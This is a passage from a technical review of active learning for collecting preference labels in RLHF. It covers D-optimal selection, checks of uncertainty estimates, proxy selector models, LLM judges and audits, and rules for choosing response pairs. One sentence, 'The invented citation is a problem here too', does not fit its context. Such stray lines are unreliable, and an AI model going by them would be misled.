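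*D-optimal* selection chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible. As *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, the determinant moves inversely with the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. If $M$ is the information from existing labels, adding one comparison with $w = p(1-p)$ gives

$$\det(M + w\,dd^{\top}) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + w\,d^{\top}M^{-1}d\big)$$

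Suppose the company has 20 units of information about the weight on length and 1 unit about correctness. So far, length seems not to matter, and the estimated weight on correctness is 0.7. Three candidate comparisons have these scores:

| Comparison | $d$ (length, correctness) | Predicted probability | Factor by which the determinant grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long and a short reply, equally correct | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1.05 |
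| A right and a wrong answer of equal length | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| Two nearly identical replies | (0, 0.2) | 0.53 | 1.01 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick the first comparison, though there is already good evidence for the model's prediction of a tie. D-optimal selection picks the second because the weight on correctness is still very uncertain. The nearly identical replies score lowest, as they do under expected gradient length.

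Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They trained a small network on features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which made about 20,000 pairs, and each rule selected 125 to 1,000 of them. D-optimal selection, with or without the information from earlier labels, produced better rankings of responses than entropy, BatchBALD (a version of BALD for choosing whole batches) and the other rules, and its results varied less between runs. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so they lacked much of the inconsistency of human labels.

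Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so Shen and colleagues score each pair by how much the determinant would change if its weight in the full pool changed slightly. This is fast, but two copies of the same comparison get the same score and can both enter the batch. Shen and colleagues found that smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better, perhaps partly because they contained fewer repeats.

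The method assumes that the features contain whatever people care about and that the reward is close to a weighted sum of them. Shen and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's features already come close to this, but also say that selection would suffer if the features were uninformative or noisy. The invented citation is a problem here too, since a quality that the features miss leaves $d$ small and the score low. Retraining the network also changes the features, so the developer has to recompute the information from past labels each time.

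A hundred comparisons cannot determine a thousand weights, so with few labels the determinant is zero until the developer adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal, which acts as a prior. The formula then first selects mainly pairs with large differences in features that no label has tested, much as coverage rules would. The factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the weak model's predictions, and an overconfident prediction of 0.95 cuts a comparison's score to about a fifth of its value at 0.5. Some versions remove this dependence by leaving the factor out. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that such designs may not be optimal, and in Shen and colleagues' tests the version without the factor did worse.

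Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal selection considers how wide the range of plausible reward gaps is but not where it lies. If the gap for one pair is between 2 and 6, the first response is clearly better and the exact size hardly matters. If the gap for another pair is between −0.3 and 0.4, either response could be better, even though the range is much narrower. They therefore favour pairs whose range includes zero, and report better results than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

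This is right if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair, but it takes many labels when people are nearly indifferent. With a true gap of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and identifying it would take about 1,500 labels on that one pair. Zhao and Jun's analysis assumes that no pair is an exact tie. D-optimal selection doesn't consider which response wins, but this is a smaller fault in chatbot training than Zhao and Jun imply, because getting near-ties wrong does little harm there.

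### The features matter more than the method

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on fixed features, an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned models, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and a single weighted sum whose uncertainty comes from a matrix like $M$. It counts a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges of the two rewards don't overlap. A method scores well if many of its correct predictions are confident and few of its wrong ones are.

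The weighted sum performed best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. All four methods were similarly well calibrated. The choice of starting model made a bigger difference than the choice of method. The two methods that use fixed features did much better with features from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with features from a general language model. With the general model, the two methods that fine-tune it did better than the two that use fixed features.

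This suggests that a company about to collect feedback should look for a good existing reward model to supply the features before comparing estimators. But people's preferences about medical advice, for example, may depend on qualities that an older reward model never had to represent. The training sets contained between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method works best with the first few hundred labels. It also does not test active learning.

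### A test to run first

Some methods take the link between uncertainty and error for granted, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which assumes that a reward's error is bounded by a function of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) shows why a developer should check this link. It ranked predictions by confidence on three preference datasets and measured the error on the most confident half. With dropout, ensembles and several other methods, that half generally had lower error than a random half, but the size of the difference varied between datasets.

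A developer can adapt Gleave and Irving's oracle test as follows:

1. Draw about 200 comparisons at random from the pool and keep them out of training.
2. Record the model's predicted probability and epistemic uncertainty for each one.
3. Ask several people to label each comparison, and take the error to be the difference between the predicted probability and the share of people who chose the first response.
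4. Rank the comparisons by uncertainty and by error. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between a comparison's two ranks and there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The sample has to be random because comparisons the selector picked would leave out the areas where it is confidently wrong. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so a result of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

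Label noise makes a real correlation look weaker. If the model's probabilities are typically off by 0.15, noise would more than halve the measured correlation even with ten labels per comparison, and labeling 200 comparisons ten times each would use the whole budget of 2,000 from the earlier example. It is cheaper to run the main test with a strong existing reward model as the judge, because it gives exact probabilities, and to use human labels for a smaller check.

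Second, noise can make a useless uncertainty estimate look good. The share of people choosing a response varies most by chance when opinion is evenly divided, so measured errors are larger when the predicted probability is near 0.5, even if the prediction is right. Any score that rises near 0.5 will correlate with measured error. To rule this out, the developer can calculate the correlation separately for comparisons with similar predicted probabilities.

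How high the correlation should be depends on what the selector does with it. The table shows the result of picking the most uncertain of 16 random comparisons, assuming that uncertainty and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling:

| Rank correlation | Average percentile of the chosen comparison's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 63 |
| 0.36 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 80 |
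| 1 | 94 |

At the best correlation Gleave and Irving found between uncertainty and error, the selector would only modestly favour comparisons with above-average errors, and they saw no improvement in accuracy. A developer who finds a correlation below about 0.3 should keep choosing comparisons at random or by coverage.

An ensemble's variance can track its errors poorly for two reasons, and splitting the ensemble in half helps to tell them apart. If the two halves rank the comparisons by variance differently, the variance is mostly noise and more members should help. If the halves produce similar rankings that don't match the errors, the members share a blind spot. More members of the same kind won't remove it, so the developer needs fixed priors, better features or labels from parts of the pool that the selector has avoided.

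## Letting a different model choose

A developer can let a model other than the learner select the examples. This might be a smaller model, to save computation, or a larger one, because the learner has too few labels to choose well. The selecting model's uncertainty is useful only if both models find the same examples hard.

### A small model choosing for a large one

In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) had a proxy model do all the selecting for a large model that took more compute to train. They labelled a random 2% of each dataset, trained the proxy on it, and let the proxy pick further examples it was least confident about, retraining it each round. They trained the large model on the labelled examples only after they had used up the label budget.

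For CIFAR-10, the large model was ResNet164, an image network that took four hours to train, and the smallest proxy was ResNet20, which took half an hour. Trained on all the data, ResNet20 misclassified 7.6% of images and ResNet164 about 5.1%. ResNet164 still did about as well when trained on images selected by ResNet20 as on its own selections, and selection ran up to seven times faster. To classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, a simple text classifier called fastText selected the training data for a 29-layer network, which cut selection time by a factor of up to 41.9 with no significant increase in error.

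A less accurate model can do this because selection uses only the order of the scores. Here are invented probabilities that the first reply wins, for four pairs in which people do prefer the first reply:

| Pair | Large learner | Small model of the same kind | Accurate model of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

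The small model predicts the wrong winner for D, but it ranks the pairs by uncertainty in the same order as the learner: D, C, B, A. Its mistake hardly matters for selection, because moving a prediction from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the predicted winner but not the uncertainty. The third model predicts every winner correctly but is the worse selector, because under its ranking B would be labeled first and D last.

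Coleman and colleagues found that real networks gave results much like those in the first two columns. On CIFAR-10, rankings from networks of different depths correlated about as well as rankings from two training runs of the same network. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the entropy rankings from a network with 3.5 million parameters agreed closely with those from a network with 25.6 million.

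When the task was to predict an Amazon review's rating from one to five stars, neither the proxy nor the large network beat random choice. Mussmann and Liang's formula may explain this, since it predicts little gain when the final error is high, and reviews with three and four stars are often hard to tell apart. The proxies were weak only in that they were small. The smallest budget on CIFAR-10 was 5,000 labels, or 10% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can choose well with a hundred labels.

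### When one model's choices don't suit another

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, got much worse results with text. They used three kinds of classifier: a support vector machine using word counts, a convolutional network, and an LSTM, which reads words in sequence. Each selected training data from four collections of sentences, questions and reviews, using up to three acquisition rules. They trained every classifier on every selection and compared it with the same classifier trained on randomly chosen data.

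Classifiers trained on data they chose themselves beat those trained on random data in 60.9% of cases. Classifiers trained on another classifier's choices did so in only 37.5%. The worst failure was on customer reviews, where a committee of LSTMs chose a fifth of the pool. A convolutional network reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on those reviews and 74.1% when trained on random ones. Always guessing the more common class would have scored about 64%.

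Mismatch does not fully explain that failure, because the LSTM was a poor selector for any learner. Even the LSTM itself did worse on its own committee's choices than on random reviews. Using a different model as the selector also did not always hurt. On film reviews, the support vector machine scored 69.4% with the convolutional network's choices, 69.0% with its own and 68.2% with random ones. Selection worked most reliably on the collection with the lowest error, as Mussmann and Liang's formula would predict. On the others, selection brought little benefit, so there was little to lose by changing the model.

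Transfer worked better for finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. On the larger of two collections, one model scored 77.6 with random data, 79.1 with data it chose itself and 78.7 with data chosen by a quite different network. The other network's choices therefore gave roughly three quarters of the gain that the model got from its own.

Lowell and colleagues point out that labelled data usually stays in use longer than the model that selected it. This applies to preference comparisons, which a company may keep for years while replacing its reward model several times. Each new reward model is then trained on comparisons that the old one chose, with gaps in the areas it never selected, whereas a randomly selected set would not depend on the old model's choices.

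A later experiment found that transfer can fail when the selecting model and the model being trained come from different families. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) used *distilled* selectors, which are small models trained to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. Accuracy did not drop when DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT, chose examples for BERT, but it fell noticeably when DistilBERT chose for ELECTRA, a model of a different family. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when full-sized BERT chose for ELECTRA, so DistilBERT's small size was not the cause.

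They also trained several models on 1% of a news dataset and correlated their uncertainties on the rest. With one narrow exception, each model's uncertainties correlated most strongly with those of its own teacher or student. The same check needs no new labels, so a developer can run it before relying on a selector that uses less compute. It involves training the selector and the target model on the existing labels, scoring a few thousand pool examples with each, and comparing the rankings.

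If the only reason for using another model is to save compute, rescoring less of the pool may be safer. Tsvigun and colleagues found that the more uncertain half of the pool after one round contained at least 98% of the examples that full scoring would have selected in the next. They therefore rescored mainly the uncertain examples. Over a complete run, this cut ELECTRA's time from 4.2 hours to 2.6, slightly less than the 2.7 hours that DistilBERT needed to score the whole pool. However, the model might never rescore an example that it is confidently wrong about. Tsvigun and colleagues reduced that risk by scoring the whole pool in the first few rounds and rescoring a small sample of the confident examples afterwards.

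### Newer tests with language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 support the same distinction between model size and family. In most of them, the model selects from pretraining text or from prompts that already have answers, so the results show whether data chosen by one model suits another, but not how many human labels this selection saves.

Small selectors do well when they choose data for larger models in the same family. *SPICE* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, used models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters to pick a tenth of the data for models of 70 billion or more. The large models did at least as well when trained on this tenth as on all the data. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subsets found with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The two models' rankings of the subsets had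 a correlation of 0.82, but this comes from a single check and applies to whole subsets, which are easier to rank consistently than individual examples.

Selecting data with a model from a different family has given poor results. In the *SPICE* tests, Qwen2-7B did best on data it had chosen itself and did not do well on data chosen by LLaMA2-7B, a model of the same size. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) used data selected with Qwen for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 0.030 below a stratified baseline, a difference well within chance. When the proportions of the different kinds of data came from Qwen but the values of individual examples came from Llama, the Llama model scored 0.091 above the baseline, which was unlikely to be chance. A developer whose selector comes from a different family might therefore use it to decide how many comparisons to take from each topic,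 and use the model being trained or random sampling to choose the comparisons within each topic.

It is less clear how small the selector can be. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), proxies with 125 million or more parameters chose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model, and every size did much better than random choice. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training used a quarter of the large model's compute. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that larger proxies generally chose better data. On some tasks, though, a proxy chose better data than the model it stood in for, so the learner's own ranking is not always the best one to imitate.

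High correlation over a whole pool can also hide bad choices at the top of the list, the only part that people label. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses a stricter measure for choosing between datasets. It takes the few datasets that the small model ranks highest, finds the one that works best for the large model, and measures how far that dataset falls short of the best one overall.

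### A large model choosing for a small learner

A large pretrained model can select examples before there are any labels. Bayer and Reuter (2024), in *ActiveLLM*, used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large to choose training texts for BERT classifiers. They didn't train the large models or compute any uncertainty score. They simply asked for a selection, with a prompt built as follows:

1. Tell the model to act as the active learning component for a human annotator, and to choose 32 of the texts below.
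2. Optionally, add the annotator's guidelines, and advice to look for informative and varied examples.
3. Ask for a list of text numbers, either straight away, after some step-by-step reasoning, or after an explanation of each choice.
4. Append a numbered batch of unlabelled texts.

People then label the 32 texts, and BERT trains on them. The prompt includes the advice because without it, the models often described general selection strategies instead of choosing texts. It also repeats the number of texts to pick, because the models tended to pick the wrong number when they had to explain every choice. A second version of the prompt lists the texts from earlier rounds so that the model can continue choosing.

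Bayer and Reuter report that this significantly improved BERT's accuracy with few labels and did better than traditional active learning. However, traditional methods are a weak baseline at this budget, since choosing by entropy did worse than random choice in Guo and colleagues' tests. The more important comparisons are with random choice and DEUCE.

The prompt also contains nothing about what BERT has already learned. The selection depends on the large model's general judgment of which texts are informative, so it works without labels but cannot adapt to BERT's particular mistakes. It is best seen as a way to choose a varied first batch.

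For chatbot feedback, prompt length limits how many comparisons the model can choose from. Two hundred comparisons of 600 words each come to 120,000 words, so a pool of 50,000 comparisons would not fit. The developer would have to draw a random subset first, and the model could select only from that subset. A group that makes up 3% of the pool would have about six members in a subset of 200, but a group that makes up 0.1% would usually have none. Bayer and Reuter suspected that a fairly small batch would be enough to find useful examples, which is plausible for common topics.

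A large model can also supply starting guesses instead of picking from a list. Senthilkumar and Menzies (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?*, tried this on 49 software engineering tasks, such as finding program settings that make a system fast without using much energy. A label in these tasks is a measurement or an expert's assessment. They cite evidence that experts produce only 10 to 20 good labels an hour, so they limited each task to a few dozen labels. A language model proposed promising settings to try first, and then an active learner took over.

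These warm starts significantly improved the results on tasks with a small or moderate number of settings. On the 20 tasks with the most settings, from 11 to 38, a statistical method called a Gaussian process did better. The goal was to find one excellent combination of settings rather than to predict well everywhere, so the results apply only loosely to reward models. But they suggest that a language model's background knowledge is most useful when the inputs are few and meaningful. A developer should show the model the actual replies rather than a thousand unnamed features.

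### Having a model label the rest

A model that can recognise which comparisons are worth labelling can often label many of them itself. People then need to label only part of the pool, and a cheaper judge labels the rest.

Tsvigun and colleagues used this idea to fix the mismatch between families. DistilBERT chose examples for people to label, and BERT trained on those labels and then labelled the rest of the pool. After filtering out labels that looked wrong, they trained ELECTRA on the human and automatic labels together. This largely removed the loss from mismatch, because BERT was suited to DistilBERT's choices and ELECTRA was no longer trained on them alone. Results were worse when DistilBERT also did the labelling. Tsvigun and colleagues warn that a labelling model much weaker than the final learner can do more harm than good, and they recommend comparing both versions on held-out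 data.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, applied a similar division of work to a chatbot. Their pipeline starts from Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on about 3,000 example conversations:

1. The chatbot writes four responses to each of 16,800 prompts.
2. A selector picks a small share of these responses, and an expert scores them from 0 to 5.
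3. A second copy of Llama-2 trains on the scores and becomes the evaluator, or *proxy reward oracle*.
4. The evaluator scores all the other responses.
5. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, and the chatbot trains on the pairs with DPO.

They compared random selection with Coreset, the coverage rule that spreads its choices as widely as possible. The table shows the change in the chatbot's score, averaged over nine runs, when Coreset used features of the prompts. The chatbot started at 3.15 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of following instructions, and at 43.11 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

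| Expert scores | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, Coreset | MMLU, random | MMLU, Coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +1.20 | +1.54 |

The evaluator was trained on 1,500 of the 1,700 expert scores and supplied about 15,000 preference pairs. Using the 1,700 scores directly improved the chatbot by less than 0.1 points. Labelling the rest with the evaluator therefore helped far more than choosing what to label first. Random choice and Coreset mostly differed by less than the variation between runs, which was typically about half a point.

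The weak selector was a problem in this experiment too. On MMLU, Coreset beat random choice only when the starting chatbot was good. With the worst of the three starting versions, it did about as well as random choice or worse. Chen and colleagues expected the chosen examples to lower the evaluator's error on held-out data, but found no consistent effect, so even the small gains have no clear explanation. The expert was also a GPT model. Human scores would be noisier, and the evaluator might need more of them.

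A weak evaluator can be adequate here because step 5 uses only the best and worst of four responses, and the difference between those is usually large. But using only the extremes exaggerates any bias. If the evaluator scores long answers slightly too high, it will often rank the longest of the four best, and the chatbot will train on thousands of pairs with the same bias towards length.

*RLTHF* (2025) reverses the order by having a general-purpose language model label all the comparisons first, from written instructions. A reward model trains on those labels, and its scores on its own training data then show which labels are probably wrong. People check and correct those labels, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports quality comparable to that of fully human labelling while removing most of the human work.

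The reward model thus sends a comparison to a person when the label conflicts with the pattern in all the others. Suppose the language model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,000 wrong. Half of the errors are isolated slips. Many correctly labelled pairs contradict each one, so the reward model gives the wrong label a low probability and sends the comparison to a person. The other 500 errors come from a consistent preference for confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones. The reward model learns this preference from the labels and gives them a high probability, so it doesn't send those comparisons to a person.

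If people correct every slip, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the remaining errors all favor confident answers. When a reward model trains on thousands of labels, random errors partly cancel out, but the model will reproduce a consistent error. It will therefore learn to prefer confident answers as strongly as it would have without the corrections.

### Mistakes that never reach a person

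If only doubtful cases go to people, nobody checks the labels that the selector and the judge both confidently get wrong.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of comparisons, and a person decides whenever they disagree:

| | Both judges wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 1% | 18% |
| They share 80% of their mistakes | 8% | 4% |

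The second case leaves eight times as many errors but looks better on the usual measures, because the judges agree more often and people have less to do. High agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

A selector should resemble the learner, as DistilBERT resembles BERT, so that its choices suit the learner. But a judge that checks another model's labels should resemble that model as little as possible. If selector, judge and learner all come from one family of language models, the selector's choices transfer well to the learner, but the judge is poor at checking labels.

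An audit protects directly against shared mistakes. People label a random sample of the comparisons that the judge labelled and nobody reviewed. The sample should include high-confidence comparisons, because the shared mistakes are among them. An audit tests whether the automatic labels are right, whereas a random baseline tests whether selection saves labels.

An audit reliably catches widespread errors. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, even a perfect judge would match a single labeller only 85% of the time because people disagree. In an audit of 200 comparisons, a perfect judge would conflict with about 30 labels. If the judge is wrong about a fifth of all comparisons, the number rises to about 58, an increase that is easy to detect.

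Errors in a small group are easier to overlook. If the judge is always wrong about a group that makes up 3% of comparisons, the audit will contain about six of them, and the expected number of conflicts rises only from 30 to 34, a change that chance alone often causes. Breaking the results down by topic would help, because five conflicts among six comparisons on one topic would happen by chance only about once in 2,500 audits. This works if the developer's topics happen to isolate the group. If a problem affects 0.1% of comparisons, the audit has an 82% chance of containing no examples of it.

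An audit of any size would miss errors that the auditors make too. If hurried labellers also prefer confident wrong answers, their labels will agree with the judge's. To find these errors, the developer has to give part of the sample to people with enough time and expertise to check the facts.

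## Choosing which prompts and response pairs to compare

Collecting preference comparisons requires choosing prompts, which determine the topics the labels cover, and pairs of responses, which determine how useful each label is for training.

In the earlier example, each of the 50,000 prompts had only two replies, so choosing the prompt also determined the pair. With 16 replies per prompt, there would be six million possible comparisons. A selector that ranks them all in one list could fill a whole batch of 100 with pairs from a single prompt. The simplest way to prevent this is to allow one pair per prompt and to choose prompts and pairs by separate rules.

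### Entropy for prompts, reward gap for responses

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule with a separate step for each choice. It applies to a chatbot that trains with DPO, and each round works as follows:

1. Draw a large random set of prompts and estimate the entropy of the chatbot's answers to each one.
2. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy and have the current chatbot write two responses to each.
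3. Keep the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' implicit rewards.
4. Collect labels for those pairs, then retrain the chatbot from its original version on all the labels so far.

The scores in steps 1 and 3 are

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_n \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big|\hat{r}(x,y_1) - \hat{r}(x,y_2)\big|$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are sampled answers and $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward from DPO.

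Step 3 is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, which would keep the smallest gaps. Muldrew and colleagues argue that a large gap means a confident prediction, and that correcting a confident mistake is very useful for training. DPO's gradient weights each comparison by $\sigma(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w))$, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the model was 95% confident, the weight is 0.05 when it was right and 0.95 when it was wrong.

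This argument is weaker than it looks. Let $s$ be the model's confidence in its predicted winner and $q$ the chance that the prediction is wrong. The expected weight is

$$(1-q)(1-s) + qs = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\big(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

A pair with no gap always has a weight of ½. A confident prediction has a higher expected weight only if the model is wrong more than half the time. If it is 95% confident and wrong 20% of the time, the expected weight is 0.23. But the gradient also depends on how differently the parameters would have to change to make each response more likely, and this difference is probably greater when the responses have little in common. The rule may therefore work because it finds contrasting responses, whether or not it finds mistakes.

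Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on models with about a billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The rule raised the win rate by 1–6% on average. They had considered using GPT-3.5 because it was cheaper, but when they asked each judge twice about the same 50 pairs, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for GPT-4. Random choices would agree half the time, so labels from GPT-3.5 would have been mostly noise.

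The rule has two weaknesses at the start of a project. Before any training, all implicit rewards are zero, so step 3 cannot rank the pairs and only the entropy step works. The entropy step also favours prompts with long answers, because its formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. A 200-token answer with an entropy of 0.5 per token scores 100, while a five-token answer with 1.5 per token scores 7.5, although the chatbot's uncertainty per token is higher in the short one. Dividing by length would reduce this bias.

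### Prompts whose answers differ in quality

High entropy can also mean that the chatbot has many ways of wording the same answer. *Preference variance* instead measures how much a prompt's responses differ in the eyes of a reward model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define it as

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\Big]$$

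over pairs of responses that the chatbot writes to prompt $x$. Every pair counts in both orders, so the average probability is always ½ and the variance lies between 0 and 0.25. If four responses have rewards of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, it is about 0.002. With rewards of 3.0, 2.6, 0 and −1, it is 0.15. Guo, Li and colleagues contrast a question about whether the chatbot is an AI assistant, which gets much the same reply every time, with a question about how to hack a computer, where the replies could range from a refusal to full instructions.

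They prove that a prompt's DPO gradient is no larger than a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Low variance therefore means a small update, but high variance does not guarantee a large or useful one. The bound also cannot apply to the first step of training if the labels come from people. All implicit rewards are zero at that step, so the variance computed from the policy is zero too, even though DPO still makes a nonzero update.

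The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Guo, Li and colleagues computed the variance with a separate reward model and five responses per prompt, then trained chatbots on either the high-variance half of the prompts or a random half. With Llama 3.1 8B and prompts from real conversations, the high-variance half gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2%, compared with 33.6% for the random half. On another set of prompts, the figures were 36.2% and 34.9%. With a different chatbot, the advantage was 3.4 points on one set and only 0.2 on the other. Choosing prompts by variance also did better than choosing those with the largest reward gap between any two responses. This held for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the selector can apparently be quite small.

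In their most striking result, training on the top 10% of prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. This is harder to interpret because they reported no comparison with a random 10%, so part of the gain might come from training for fewer steps. They also describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

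### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the chatbot writes four responses. The reward model gives each one an estimated reward and a plausible range, based on the spread of its ensemble:

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and brief | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| B: correct but padded | 2.6 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
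| C: asks the user for more details | 0.0 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| D: off topic | −1.0 | −1.2 to −0.8 |

Write $r_j$ for a response's estimated reward, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ for the ends of its range. The highest plausible probability that $j$ beats $k$ is $\sigma(u_j - l_k)$, and the lowest is $\sigma(l_j - u_k)$. Six rules for choosing a pair give four different answers:

| Rule | How it chooses | Its choice |
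|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Smallest $\lvert r_j - r_k \rvert$ | A and B, a gap of 0.4 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draw a random reward for each response from its range and take the highest, then redraw until a different response comes first | A and B |
| Maximum information | Largest $\sigma(u_j - l_k) - \sigma(l_j - u_k)$ | C and D, where C's chance of winning could be anything from 31% to 94% |
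| Largest gap, as in Muldrew and colleagues' rule | Largest $\lvert r_j - r_k \rvert$ | A and D, a gap of 4.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | The highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | A and D about 69% of the time, otherwise another mix of a good response and a bad one |
| DeltaUCB | Largest $\sigma(u_j - l_k)$ | A and C, which could be 5.0 points apart |

Maximum information is a form of maximum disagreement because it picks the pair whose outcome varies most across the plausible rewards. Here, the label would show whether people prefer a request for details to an off-topic reply. That would help the reward model, but a chatbot gains little from learning which of two poor replies is better.

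Uncertainty sampling and double Thompson sampling agree here only because the two best responses are also the closest in reward. If C and D had been closest, uncertainty sampling would have shown people two bad responses, while double Thompson sampling would still have chosen A and B. Double Thompson sampling comes from research on *dueling bandits*, which studies how to find the best option by comparing two at a time. Many dueling bandit methods also try to avoid showing bad options while they learn, which makes sense when the people giving feedback are customers who need a good answer. MaxMinLCB, another dueling bandit method, first picks A, the response with the best worst case against any other response, and then B, the response most likely to beat A.

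Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB are both designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality, but they treat uncertainty differently. DeltaUCB always chooses C over D as the weaker response, because C might turn out to be even worse. Labeling the pair then shows a clear contrast and improves a poorly known estimate.

### A test with thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues proposed these two quality-gap rules and compared them with the alternatives. Thirty language models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the selector picked two of the 30 responses. The language model Qwen 3 235B scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the selector trained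 on the new labels.

They then used each set of comparisons in two separate ways, always starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They trained a chatbot with DPO and averaged its scores on four tests of mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a reward model and tested it on a benchmark called RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 and 0.290, along with the judge's average scores for the responses in each pair:

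| How the pair was chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain on reward benchmark | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| Maximum information | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
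| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| Large model against small model | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

The last two columns explain most of the DPO results. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as designed, but the two responses in a pair were only 0.2 to 0.3 points apart, so the chatbot had little contrast to learn from. Maximum information failed because DPO was training the chatbot to imitate mediocre answers. It mostly chose small, erratic models, whose scores are hard to predict, and even its preferred responses averaged 3.67, below the 4.04 average of all the randomly chosen responses.

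The two quality-gap rules selected pairs with gaps of more than 2.5 points and nearly tripled the gain from random pairs. They needed the judge to score only two responses per prompt, whereas finding the true best and worst required scoring all 30. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better chatbots than random choice did with 60,000.

The highest average after DPO came from a method that uses no selector and no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that people would prefer the larger model's response. Its lead over double reversed Thompson sampling comes from the chat test. On the other three tests, the average gains were 0.077 for the fixed pairing and 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling, a difference within the noise. For general chat, active learning offered no clear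 improvement over a fixed rule that needs no labels.

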